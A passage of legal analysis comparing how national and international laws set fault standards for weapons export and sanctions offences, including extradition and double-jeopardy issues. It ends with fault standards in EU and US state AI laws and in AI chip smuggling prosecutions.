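Resolution 1540 required every state to control exports, which gave suppliers less reason to choose a state with weak controls. It did much less to reduce differences in punishment, because each state decides which penalties are "appropriate".

Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law who has advised Japanese disarmament delegations, criticised this in *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)*, a commentary published by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, arguing that the required measures are not specific enough to be effective and that many developing countries with little experience of export controls would not know what to enact. The resolution also sets no deadline, so a state that has done nothing is technically not yet in breach. He recommended more regular seminars for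 officials and members of parliament rather than a definition of the penalties.

Asada's criticism also applies to fault, though he did not discuss it. A government with no experience of export controls has to decide whether to jail a careless exporter, and the resolution gives it no guidance on this.

Bauer shows why the word "appropriate" does not settle how severe a penalty should be. A penalty might be appropriate to the harm the export caused or could have caused, to the offender's intent, or to the penalties for comparable crimes in the same country. A careless sale that supplies a weapons programme deserves a severe penalty if judged by harm but a light one if judged by intent.

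The Security Council created the 1540 Committee, with a group of experts, to examine what states have done. The experts record each state's measures in a matrix, which the committee treats as a reference tool rather than a test of compliance. They note whether a state has criminal or civil penalties but do not rule on whether these are appropriate. The committee's reviews rely heavily on the matrix. Because it has no heading for fault, the reviews can show how many states have penalties but not how many require knowledge.

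### Extradition between states with different fault standards

Dual criminality, the rule that conduct must be a crime in both countries, limits what prosecutors can do about a suspect abroad, especially when the requesting state's offence requires less fault than the requested state's.

The Supreme Court of Canada considered a difference in fault in *United States v Fischbacher* (2009). The United States sought Henry Fischbacher's extradition for first-degree murder, accusing him of beating and drowning his wife in Arizona. In Canada, that crime usually requires planning and deliberation. According to York University's *Canada v. Fischbacher*, the extradition judge found no evidence of either but thought there was enough evidence for second-degree murder. The Canadian justice minister still ordered Fischbacher's surrender for first-degree murder.

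In *Minister of Justice of Canada v. Henry C. Fischbacher* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether the elements of the foreign and Canadian offences had to match for extradition. Arizona's definition of premeditation is arguably easier to satisfy than Canada's requirement of planning and deliberation, since it can cover a killer who reflected only briefly. The Ontario Court of Appeal had ruled against the minister, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld his extradition order because dual criminality concerns the conduct, not the legal definition of the offence.

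The decision helps a requesting state only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. Fischbacher's alleged conduct was murder under Canadian law, whatever its degree. Suppose instead that Germany asked the United States to extradite the careless manager who never opened the warning emails. Gross negligence is enough for a German weapons offence, but the American offence requires knowledge. A US court should refuse, unless the facts also amounted to another crime.

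The outcome is less certain for a manager who suspected the customer. An extradition court usually asks whether the evidence is strong enough to justify a trial, and does not decide whether he is guilty. If New Zealand requested his extradition from the United States, a judge might find that his failure to ask questions could amount to wilful blindness. He would then go to New Zealand, where a jury could convict him on proof of recklessness alone.

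The European Convention on Extradition of 1957 limits this kind of result. If prosecutors change the description of the offence after a surrender, they can continue only if extradition would also have been possible for the new offence. A manager surrendered for intentional conduct could argue against a conviction for gross negligence if the surrendering state does not punish gross negligence.

Within the EU, dual criminality matters less. Under the European arrest warrant, courts do not check it for 32 listed categories of crime if the maximum sentence in the requesting state is at least three years. The categories include illicit trafficking in weapons and in nuclear materials. Germany's offence of furthering a chemical weapons programme through gross negligence has a maximum sentence of three years. If a court classed that offence as weapons trafficking, France could have to surrender a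 grossly negligent manager whom French law would not punish. France could still refuse if the manager had acted on French territory.

Currie (2024), in *When and Where Is a Crime a Crime*, argues that the principle may qualify as a "principle of fundamental justice" under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. If courts agreed, the principle would have constitutional protection. Canada's legislature would then find it harder to weaken, and a treaty requiring Canada to extradite people for conduct it did not punish could face a challenge.

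Lerch's extradition shows that a prosecution can go ahead even if some charges fail. *1A.108/2005* (2005), a ruling by Switzerland's highest court, the Bundesgericht, concerns an anonymised man who is almost certainly Lerch. Germany accused him of helping to develop centrifuges for Libya and of assisting attempted treason. Swiss police arrested him in November 2004. He appealed against his extradition, and the court allowed the appeal only in part.

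Swiss and German law both punish intentional help with nuclear weapons and define intention in much the same way, so the fault standard was probably not the obstacle. The treason charge was more difficult, because states traditionally refuse to extradite people for political offences. A German diplomat told Arms Control Today that Germany could not try Lerch for treason. The likely reason is the terms of his extradition. Germany convicted him on the weapons and export charges.

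### How prosecutors divided the cases

The Khan prosecutions give little sign that anyone chose a court for its fault standard. Germany arrested Urs Tinner, a Swiss citizen, and Switzerland later prosecuted him. Switzerland arrested Lerch, a German citizen, and Germany prosecuted him. Both countries restrict the extradition of their own citizens, so nationality is a simpler explanation for where the two men were tried. Wisser and Geiges stood trial in South Africa, where they lived and had done much of the work.

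Prosecutors had some choice over where to try Lerch. After Wisser's plea in 2007, the Mail & Guardian reported that Lerch was the next target, whether through extradition to South Africa or a second trial in Germany. South Africa had Wisser, who had agreed to testify, and much of the physical evidence. In the end Germany tried Lerch without that help.

German prosecutors sent fifteen requests for legal assistance in the case. One prosecutor told the US consulate in Frankfurt that only Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia had responded. She said the United States and Britain were among those that had answered only partly or not at all, and that South Africa's refusal was particularly damaging. She gave this lack of cooperation as the reason for the plea bargain.

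Rules of evidence may give prosecutors a stronger reason to prefer one country than the fault standard does. Bauer notes that courts in Germany and the Netherlands can hear intelligence information, though Dutch courts require other evidence to support it. British courts do not admit it, so investigators there must use it to find admissible evidence. If the only proof of a trader's knowledge comes from an intelligence agency, the same charge could succeed in Germany and fail in Britain.

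Prosecutors also choose between offences within one country, which is often easier than moving a case abroad. Bauer observes that prosecutors may not have to prove intent if a trader supplied an embargoed organisation. A British prosecutor can similarly fall back on strict liability for an unlicensed export, as happened with the aluminium exporter A. M. Castle.

### Two prosecutions for one act

When a supply chain crosses several borders, more than one state may be able to prosecute the same person for the same shipment. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits a second trial only within the same state, according to the UN committee that monitors it. A trader acquitted in one country may therefore still be tried in another.

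European states in the Schengen area, which have abolished routine border checks between them, go further. In *Van Esbroeck* (2006), a Norwegian court convicted a man of importing drugs, and Belgium then prosecuted him for exporting the same drugs. The Court of Justice of the EU held that these could be the same acts, though the two countries classified them differently. In *Van Straaten* (2006), it held that an acquittal for lack of evidence also prevents a second trial.

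Under these rulings, if one Schengen state acquits a trader because prosecutors could not prove knowledge, another cannot try him for the same sale under a recklessness standard. The trader would therefore benefit from being tried first in the more lenient state, and prosecutors in the stricter state would have a reason to act quickly. Either could benefit from the order of trials without moving any goods or changing where the trader did business.

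The United States gives less protection against a second prosecution. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court confirmed that the constitutional ban on double jeopardy does not prevent separate governments from prosecuting the same conduct. A trader acquitted abroad could still face American charges, though prosecutors would normally have to prove that the trader acted wilfully or knowingly.

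Wisser could have been tried again in Germany, because a conviction outside Europe does not generally bar prosecution under German law. BASIC's *Singing about Dr Khan in South Africa* reports that South African officials said their country could not extradite him there, but he was a German citizen and might have travelled home. A German court would have had to deduct any foreign punishment he had already served, but his prison terms were suspended, so there might have been little to deduct.

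## Attempts to write one fault standard for many states

A court can refuse to extradite a careless supplier if its own country's law punishes only suppliers who acted knowingly. It would lose that reason to refuse if every state required the same fault for the same conduct. Lawyers and governments have tried to align national standards more closely through model laws, treaties that define the crime, binding EU legislation, and the rulings of a court shared by many states.

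### Model laws

In 1993, before the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, lawyers were concerned that each state would carry it out without regard to what others were doing, as Tanzman and Kellman (2000) recall in *Use of the Web Edition of the Manual for National Implementation*. They helped to produce a manual of legal options, which went to every national delegation that December. The 1998 edition added a prototype statute for states that had not yet written their own. They assembled it from laws that other states had already passed, partly to make later laws more consistent.

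The prototype's ban on chemical weapons comes from Malta's law. The ban covers making, transferring and using them, but applies "knowingly" only to concealing information from the authorities. A clause from Australia punishes people who lie to inspectors "intentionally or recklessly", and one from Canada forbids "knowingly" disclosing confidential information. A state that copied these clauses would state a fault standard for lying to inspectors but not for making chemical weapons. Its courts would have to take the standard for making them from general criminal law, as courts in Canada, France and India do.

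The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) instead leaves a blank for the fault standard in every offence except conspiracy and attempt. Almost every offence begins with "any person [level of intent]", and a footnote gives "intentionally, knowingly, recklessly, or with gross negligence" as examples of what a legislature could write there. The examples don't include simple negligence or strict liability, though a state could choose either. The kit's legal notice says its texts are "not meant as model provisions" and only illustrate how national law can meet the convention's requirements.

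Leaving a blank makes sense for a text meant for every legal system, because "recklessly" has no exact equivalent in many civil-law codes. Unlike the prototype, which is silent, the brackets also show drafters that they have a decision to make, but they do nothing to help states choose the same standard.

The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), a shorter version limited to the initial measures, still leaves the fault standard blank, but it drops the examples and reduces the number of blanks from fourteen to four. One blank covers everything from using a chemical weapon to transferring one or owning a factory that makes them. Unless the drafter splits the list, all these acts will have the same fault standard, even though a soldier who fires a chemical shell is much more likely to know what it is than a courier is to know what is in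 a sealed drum.

A footnote in the 2010 kit proposes requiring chemical traders to inform the national authority when they doubt that a buyer's purposes are permitted, for example because an order is too large for the buyer's stated use. The kit also makes it an offence to withhold information that the law requires. If a legislature adopted both provisions, a prosecutor could charge the suspicious manager with failing to report his doubts, without having to prove that he knew about the mustard gas.

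For biological weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross published *A Model Law* (2005), prepared with VERTIC, a London non-profit. VERTIC issued another model in March 2023 that also covers Resolution 1540. No state has to adopt either, and national laws on biological weapons still differ widely in how they treat fault.

Ireland's *Biological Weapons Act 2011* is unusually precise about fault. A person who develops, produces or uses a biological agent or toxin for a hostile purpose is guilty only if they do so "knowingly". For possession and transfer, recklessness is enough, but it must concern whether someone developed the agent for a hostile purpose or intends to use it for one. A trader who suspects that her buyer wants a toxin for an attack, and sells it anyway, could therefore be guilty.

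Botswana's biological weapons act, as published by Botswana Laws, punishes anyone who "intentionally" releases biological agents or toxins. The paragraphs that follow, on developing, possessing, transferring or using a biological weapon, don't include the word. A prosecutor could argue that parliament left it out deliberately. English judges considered and rejected a similar argument in *Sweet v Parsley*, but a legislature that adds a fault word to only one item in a list risks the same dispute.

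Some officials doubt that a single solution for national implementation would fit all states. The BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of civil society groups, reported this view in its coverage of the Biological Weapons Convention's working group in August 2023.

### The Harvard Sussex draft convention

A treaty can go further than a model law by defining the crime and obliging its members to adopt that definition. The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group led by Matthew Meselson at Harvard and Julian Perry Robinson at Sussex, began work on such a treaty in 1996. Lawyers and officials from several countries helped develop it at workshops in 1997 and 1998. The program's *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment*, from about 2008, criticizes the "lack of harmony among national statutes" on these weapons. It also argues that Resolution 1540 could widen the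 differences, because each state writes its own law to comply.

Article I of the draft makes it a crime to "knowingly" develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use a biological or chemical weapon. It also covers anyone who knowingly helps another person do so "in any way". Article II allows a defence if the accused "reasonably believed" that the convention did not prohibit the conduct. Acting in an official capacity or under a superior's orders is no defence.

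The reasonable-belief defence covers mistakes about the law as well as the facts. Because the belief must be reasonable, the draft is stricter than the wilfulness standard in US export law, which protects people even when their honest belief is unreasonable. It is close to the German rule, which excuses a mistake about the law only if it was unavoidable.

The draft does not specify who must prove the belief. The UK Parliament could have required the accused to prove it, as it did for the defence of ignorance in the Chemical Weapons Act, while another state could have required the prosecution to disprove it. The draft also does not define "knowingly". American courts would probably have read it to include wilful blindness, but a German court might have asked whether it excluded dolus eventualis. For the offence of threatening to use a weapon, the Harvard Sussex commentary expressly leaves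 the mental element to the applicable law.

The draft would have done more to harmonize jurisdiction. Each member would have needed jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory or by its nationals, and over any use of these weapons against anyone, anywhere. A member that found a suspect on its territory would have had to extradite him or submit the case to its prosecutors, wherever the alleged offence took place. A supplier could then have avoided trial only by staying in a state that had not joined.

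The Harvard Sussex commentary argues that dual criminality would no longer block extradition, because all members would have adopted the same crimes. This is true for a manager who knew what his customer was making, but not for one who never opened the warning emails, because the draft does not require members to punish carelessness.

### Why states did not adopt the draft

Adoption required governments to sponsor the text, either in the UN General Assembly or at a conference of their own. According to the commentary, only two states, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, had publicly taken note of it by about 2008. The Netherlands presented the draft to an EU working group on international law in January 2002, and several delegations commented favourably. The British government included the idea among eleven measures in a consultation paper that April, and later said it was ready to see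 the draft taken forward.

No government seems to have published its reasons for not sponsoring the draft, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The fault clause was probably not the obstacle, since a knowledge standard with a defence of reasonable belief is fairly lenient. Governments probably worried more about the rules on officials, which would have exposed former ministers and heads of state to trial abroad only a few years after Britain had arrested the former Chilean president Augusto Pinochet.

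Governments also found a quicker alternative. In November 2001, President George W. Bush proposed that states pass their own criminal laws against biological weapons, with strong extradition rules. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required all UN members to legislate, without waiting for anyone to ratify a treaty.

The draft's supporters also worried that a treaty might set the fault standard too high. *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction*, a 2001 article in *OPCW Synthesis* presenting the draft, warned of signs of a possible effort to criminalize only the use of biological weapons with "lethal intent". It argued that this would legitimize weapons designed to incapacitate people rather than kill them, and that the test should be "hostile intent". If negotiators agree on a narrow standard, states may treat it as the accepted limit of the crime.

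### Fault in the treaties that states did adopt

The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, adopted in 2005, shows what fault standard governments were willing to accept. More than 120 states have joined it. Under Article 2, a person commits an offence if he "unlawfully and intentionally" possesses radioactive material, or makes or possesses a device, with the intent to cause death, serious injury, or substantial damage to property or the environment. The prosecution must therefore prove that he meant to have the material or device and meant to do harm with it.

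A supplier rarely has such a purpose. The convention covers suppliers through its rules on accomplices and on people who contribute to a group's crime. A contribution must be intentional, and the contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the offence. This would cover a manager who knew of a group's plan and cared only about the price, but states do not have to punish a manager who only suspected the plan.

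Countries wrote even this detailed formula into law differently. When the US Congress implemented the convention in 2015, it replaced "unlawfully and intentionally" with "knowingly and unlawfully" but kept the requirement of intent to cause harm. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 requires an intention to use the material for terrorism, which under British law must serve a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. A man who kept radioactive material to kill a business rival would fit the convention's definition but not this British offence, though he could face other charges.

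Another treaty from 2005, a protocol on crimes at sea, has different fault standards for different cargo. A person who ships a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon commits an offence only if he knows that it is one. If he ships equipment or materials that would contribute significantly to making such a weapon, he must also intend them to be used for that purpose. This higher standard protects carriers and sellers of ordinary goods. But it might also protect a manager who knows his goods will be used to make a weapon and says he only wanted the money. His guilt would depend on whether the court's own law treats knowledge of a result as intention.

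### EU Directive 2024/1226

The EU can require its members to punish particular conduct. Before 2024, they differed widely in how they treated violations of EU sanctions, and two of them could impose only administrative penalties. In November 2022, the member governments agreed to add sanctions violations to the serious crimes for which the EU can set minimum rules. The EU set those rules in Directive 2024/1226 in April 2024.

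Article 3 requires states to make intentional breaches of EU sanctions a crime. These include trading in banned goods, making money available to people on a sanctions list, and circumventing the rules. States must also punish breaches committed with "serious negligence" if they involve trade in military goods or in the dual-use goods on the EU's control lists. The European Commission had proposed applying this standard to most of the offences, but the final text limited it to trade in these goods.

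Suppose a manager sells thiodiglycol, which is on the dual-use list, to a trading company that will send it on to North Korea in breach of EU sanctions. He has not opened the emails from his sales staff warning him of this. If a court finds that ignoring them was serious negligence, every member state bound by the directive must treat his conduct as a crime, including France, where equivalent carelessness would not be enough for a chemical weapons offence.

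The directive does not apply if the same manager sells the solvent to a mustard gas maker in a country with no relevant EU sanctions. Each state can keep its own fault standards for weapons offences and ordinary export breaches, so the EU has harmonized only part of the law that applies to his business.

The directive also does not define "serious negligence". The EU Court of Justice had interpreted the phrase in *Intertanko* (2008), a case about pollution from ships, as a patent breach of a duty of care that the person should and could have met, given his knowledge, abilities and situation. This is close to the German approach to negligence. Under this test, an experienced chemicals exporter would find it harder to excuse unopened emails than a new employee would.

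States had until 20 May 2025 to write the directive's requirements into national law. Most missed the deadline, and in July 2025 the Commission began infringement proceedings against them. Germany amended its Foreign Trade Act in early 2026, using its existing concept of gross negligence (*Leichtfertigkeit*). The Netherlands had less to change on fault, because its Economic Offences Act already covered sanctions breaches committed without intent. The directive does not bind Denmark, which is exempt from EU criminal legislation.

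The directive also requires states to set a maximum sentence of at least five years for intentional breaches involving military or listed dual-use goods. Bauer found in 2013 that maximum sentences for export control violations ranged from 12 months in Ireland to 15 years in Germany, with six years in Sweden and the Netherlands. A state with a 12-month maximum for sanctions breaches would have to raise it to at least five years for these offences.

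### The Afrasiabi ruling

A court shared by several states can give a fault word the same meaning in all of them. The Court of Justice did this in *Afrasiabi* (2011), a case about the EU's sanctions on Iran. In 2007, a German company shipped an industrial furnace to a firm in Tehran. Prosecutors alleged that the firm was acting for an Iranian missile manufacturer on the sanctions list. The furnace never went into operation.

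The sanctions regulation banned taking part "knowingly and intentionally" in activities whose object or effect was to circumvent its rules. A Düsseldorf court deciding whether to try the suspects asked the Court of Justice what these words meant. German judges had reason to ask, because German law normally uses "knowingly" to exclude dolus eventualis, while "intentionally" includes it. Bauer cites the case to illustrate how hard it is to translate EU export rules into different languages and legal systems.

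The Court held that the regulation required both knowledge and intent. A person meets both requirements if he deliberately seeks to circumvent the sanctions, or if he is aware that his participation may have that effect and accepts the possibility. The second alternative is almost the German definition of dolus eventualis, and it applies in every member state.

The suspicious manager could therefore breach the ban on circumvention without knowing for certain who would receive his goods. He would not breach it if he was merely careless, or if he saw the risk but sincerely trusted that it would not materialize, so the ruling did not set a general recklessness standard.

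In June 2024 the EU wrote the Court's interpretation into its sanctions on Russia. The ban on circumvention now covers a person who is aware that taking part may help to circumvent the rules and accepts that possibility. An exporter can read this in the regulation without knowing the case law.

A French court must follow the *Afrasiabi* ruling when it decides whether someone breached the ban, but it may not have to when it decides whether the breach was a crime. The 2024 directive requires states to punish "intentional" breaches but does not define the word, and French lawyers traditionally do not regard accepting a risk as intention. The Court of Justice does not seem to have decided whether *Afrasiabi* also applies to the directive. If it does not, a trader could breach the ban "intentionally" under EU law and still lack the intention needed for a conviction in France.

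A shared court can also be slow. The furnace left Germany in 2007, prosecutors brought charges in 2010, and the Court ruled in December 2011. According to Bauer, the case was still pending in Germany in mid-2013.

### Whether to harmonize

The table compares the main texts, which range from advice that a legislature can ignore to a ruling that binds every court in the EU.

| Text | Fault words | Whom it binds | What states did |
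|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype statute (Tanzman and Kellman) | None in the main ban, except for concealment | Nobody | Could copy or adapt it |
| OPCW kits | "[level of intent]" | Nobody | Choose their own standard |
| Harvard Sussex draft | "Knowingly", with a defence of reasonable belief | Nobody, since states did not adopt it | Two took public note |
| Nuclear terrorism convention | "Unlawfully and intentionally", usually with intent to cause harm | States that join | More than 120 joined, some with different wording |
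| Directive 2024/1226 | Intention; serious negligence for trade in military and listed dual-use goods | EU states except Denmark | Most transposed it late |
| *Afrasiabi* | "Knowingly and intentionally", including acceptance of a foreseen possibility | Courts in all EU states | The EU added the test to its Russia sanctions |

In 2013, Bauer doubted that consistent penalties across the EU were feasible and thought they might not even be desirable. The EU then had 28 members, each with its own courts, procedures and legal traditions. A penalty also has to be proportionate to those for other crimes in the same country. She pointed out that different legal measures can have similar effects. Germany cannot prosecute a company, for example, but a fine or confiscation order may still put it out of business.

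Bauer was writing about penalties, but her argument also applies to fault. If a treaty required France to treat acceptance of a risk as intention when someone sells chemicals, intention would mean one thing in those cases and another in murder cases. This would confuse judges and juries, and lawyers would probably try to bring one meaning into line with the other. A state may reasonably not want a sanctions or weapons treaty to change its law of murder.

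Supporters of a minimum standard can reply that it avoids this problem. The 2024 directive requires states to punish certain conduct but lets them do so with their own legal concepts. Germany could use *Leichtfertigkeit*, and a common-law country such as Ireland could use recklessness or gross negligence. States can also go further than the minimum. As a further safeguard, the EU treaties let a government suspend negotiations on a criminal law directive that would affect fundamental aspects of its justice system.

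This approach still leaves some differences between countries. German and Spanish courts may disagree about when carelessness becomes serious, so the same conduct could be a crime in one country and not in the other until the Court of Justice gives more guidance. Most weapons treaties have no equivalent court. The Harvard Sussex draft would have let states take disputes about its meaning to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, but a defendant could not have brought a case there.

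These remaining differences matter less for extradition than how low the minimum fault standard is. If every state had to punish gross negligence in some form, Germany could normally obtain the extradition of a grossly negligent manager, whatever the other state called his offence. If the minimum standard were knowledge, as in the Harvard Sussex draft, it would not help in his case. That standard would probably be easier to negotiate, though, because all eight countries compared earlier already punish a manager who knows what his customer is making.

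A minimum standard alone does not protect innocent people, because states can still punish people who were less at fault than the standard requires. The 2007 Iran sanctions limited when people could be held liable. People who made funds or goods available to someone on the sanctions list incurred no liability "of any kind" if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking the ban. The EU's Russia sanctions have a similar rule.

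This rule would protect a manager deceived by forged papers, even in a country that normally fines exporters without proof of fault. The chemical and biological weapons conventions have no such rule, and neither does the 2024 directive. To catch careless suppliers and protect careful ones, drafters would need to set both a minimum and a maximum, and they could borrow the wording for each from EU law.

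## Fault standards already used in AI laws and AI chip cases

The EU's AI law includes a fault standard, but the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which regulate many of the same companies, mostly do not. None of these laws makes it a crime to train an AI model without permission, so the closest criminal cases concern the chips used for training.

### Article 101 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the Act's rules, supplies misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

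The Act does not define "negligently", but the EU's rules on cartel fines use the same phrase, and the Court of Justice has applied it to data protection. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about a German landlord's tenant records, the Court held that a company can be fined if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it realised this. The regulator doesn't have to show that the company's management knew of the breach.

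If the Court reads Article 101 in the same way, the Commission will avoid the problem that British prosecutors had with the aluminium exporter A. M. Castle. Suppose an AI company's safety team knows that a model failed a required test, and its release team launches the model without knowing about the failure. The Commission could fine the company without finding one person who knew about both the failure and the launch. But it could not fine a company that took all reasonable care and relied on test results that a contractor had skilfully faked.

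Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for intentional and negligent breaches. An intentional breach would probably still lead to a larger fine, because the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and whether the fine is proportionate.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws cover developers of "frontier models", which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents.

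California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The penalty clause does not specify a fault standard. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

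| Law | Takes effect | Fault words in the penalty clause | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 2 August 2026 | "Intentionally or negligently" | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | None | $1 million, then $3 million |

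A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face an EU fine of up to €600 million, but the Commission would have to establish fault. California's maximum is much lower, and the Attorney General probably doesn't have to prove fault, as with most civil penalties under US export law. The call for "due care" in SB 53's preamble is weak support for reading a negligence requirement into the penalty clause.

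New York changed its fault standard for false statements before the RAISE Act took effect. The original act barred developers from "knowingly" making false or misleading statements, as The National Law Review reported. The amending bill published by the New York State Senate removes "knowingly" and instead exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". This is a negligence standard in practice, because a false statement made honestly but carelessly is now a violation. California and Illinois have the same exemption, and none of the three states specifies who must prove that a statement qualifies for it.

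New York lowered the penalties in the same amendment. The earlier maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state moved from a high fault standard with heavy penalties to a low one with light penalties, mainly to bring its law closer to California's.

A developer required to follow its own framework chooses part of the standard it is held to. If it promises never to use an untested model internally, a single accidental use is a violation, but if it promises "reasonable efforts" to prevent such use, it is in violation only if it was careless. A cautious lawyer will recommend the second wording, so liability without fault may encourage companies to make vaguer promises.

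For incident reports, the fault standard depends on what starts the deadline. In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident. In New York and Illinois, it has 72 hours from learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If a developer's engineers have seen the evidence but have not concluded that an incident occurred, the developer could be late in New York even though the California deadline has arguably not started.

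Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires an annual independent audit starting in 2028. The auditor must describe any material deviations from the law, and the developer must publish a summary. A company that later repeated a deviation would struggle to claim ignorance of it. The law does not require proof of fault, but the company's knowledge would affect the size of a penalty.

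### Training without permission

No country seems to have made it a crime to train an AI model without a licence. The closest rules are in New York and Illinois, where from January 2027 a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. The statement includes the company's owners and contact details. Officials do not have to approve the model, so this is closer to registration than licensing.

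In New York, a developer that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, under a clause with no fault word. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. The engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, an earlier version of the bill, set the same daily penalty, also without a fault word.

The California and New York laws count a person as a frontier developer if they have begun training a model and intend to use enough computing power to pass the threshold. The Illinois definition doesn't mention intention, so a company that has completed a tenth of a planned 2×10^26 run could argue that it isn't a frontier developer there, because its model hasn't passed the threshold yet. The same company is clearly a frontier developer in California and New York. All three laws count later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer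 could pass the threshold without having planned to.

Legislators have proposed criminal liability for lying about a model. An early draft of California's SB 1047, summarised in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, would have extended the crime of perjury and set civil penalties for other violations. Perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement. The bill's sponsor removed the perjury provision in August 2024, and the governor vetoed the bill the next month.

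Other proposals would impose only civil liability. A New York bill listed in LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries. In 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed banning companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. The ban covered only deployment, so a company could have trained a model before joining the programme.

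### American chip prosecutions

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Under the Trump administration, authorities have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Export charges require proof of wilfulness, but prosecutors often add a charge under the smuggling statute, which uses the words "fraudulently or knowingly".

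In the largest case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly ordered the servers to make the sales look legitimate, then had them repackaged for China. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* puts the sales at $2.5 billion and the servers diverted to China at more than $510 million.

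Sun pleaded guilty to four counts. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the indictment alleged that he helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the real ones, which were already in China.

On 1 October 2026, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, in connection with $300 million worth of servers. Prosecutors allege that he knew the chips were subject to export controls and gave manufacturers false documents about the chips' destination, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. In a November 2025 case, four people allegedly used a front company, Janford Realtor, and falsified shipping documents, as Maruccia reported in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling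 Nvidia GPUs to China*.

These cases all involve alleged concealment, which makes wilfulness relatively easy to prove. They are unlikely to settle whether a broker is liable if he suspects that his customer will send the chips on to China but asks no questions.

Wilfulness could matter more when the rules change. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling investigation, on the same day in December 2025 that President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. An exporter who shipped H200s the next morning, honestly believing that he no longer needed a licence, would have a defence to a criminal charge but could still face a civil penalty. Trump's announcement did not help people who had lied about earlier shipments, because they had to follow the rules in force at the time.

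Prison sentences may be far below the 20-year maximum. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which said that the three men had violated its policies. A manufacturer deceived by false papers is in a weaker position once it has been warned. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, a computing company in Singapore, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. If Nvidia had kept selling and the chips had gone to China, prosecutors could have used the request as evidence of what Nvidia knew, much as a licence refusal can prove knowledge in Britain. The announcement of a criminal investigation into Megaspeed included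 no charges against the company or its chief executive.

### Singapore and Malaysia

In February 2025, Singapore's prosecutors instead charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers, which probably contained Nvidia chips, went from Singapore to Malaysia. The case involved transactions worth about $390 million. Courts postponed it several times in 2025 while police waited for information from abroad, and there seems to have been no verdict yet.

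Singapore's fraud offence requires dishonesty or an intention to defraud. The accused must also know that his statement "is, or might be" untrue, so someone who suspects that the named customer is fictitious can be guilty. The fault relates to the statement rather than to the export, as it does in the United States, so the prosecution does not have to prove that he knew anything about American export law. But if he had told the supplier openly that the servers were going to China, he would not have lied and so would not have committed fraud.

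Malaysia introduced a permit rule for American AI chips on 14 July 2025, using the catch-all clause in its Strategic Trade Act. Under that clause, a company that knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse an unlisted item must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting or trans-shipping it. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" is a negligence standard. No prosecution under the rule seems to have become public.

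| Case or rule | Charge or duty | Fault | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Super Micro case | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggle and defraud | Wilfulness for the export offence | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang was a fugitive in March 2026 |
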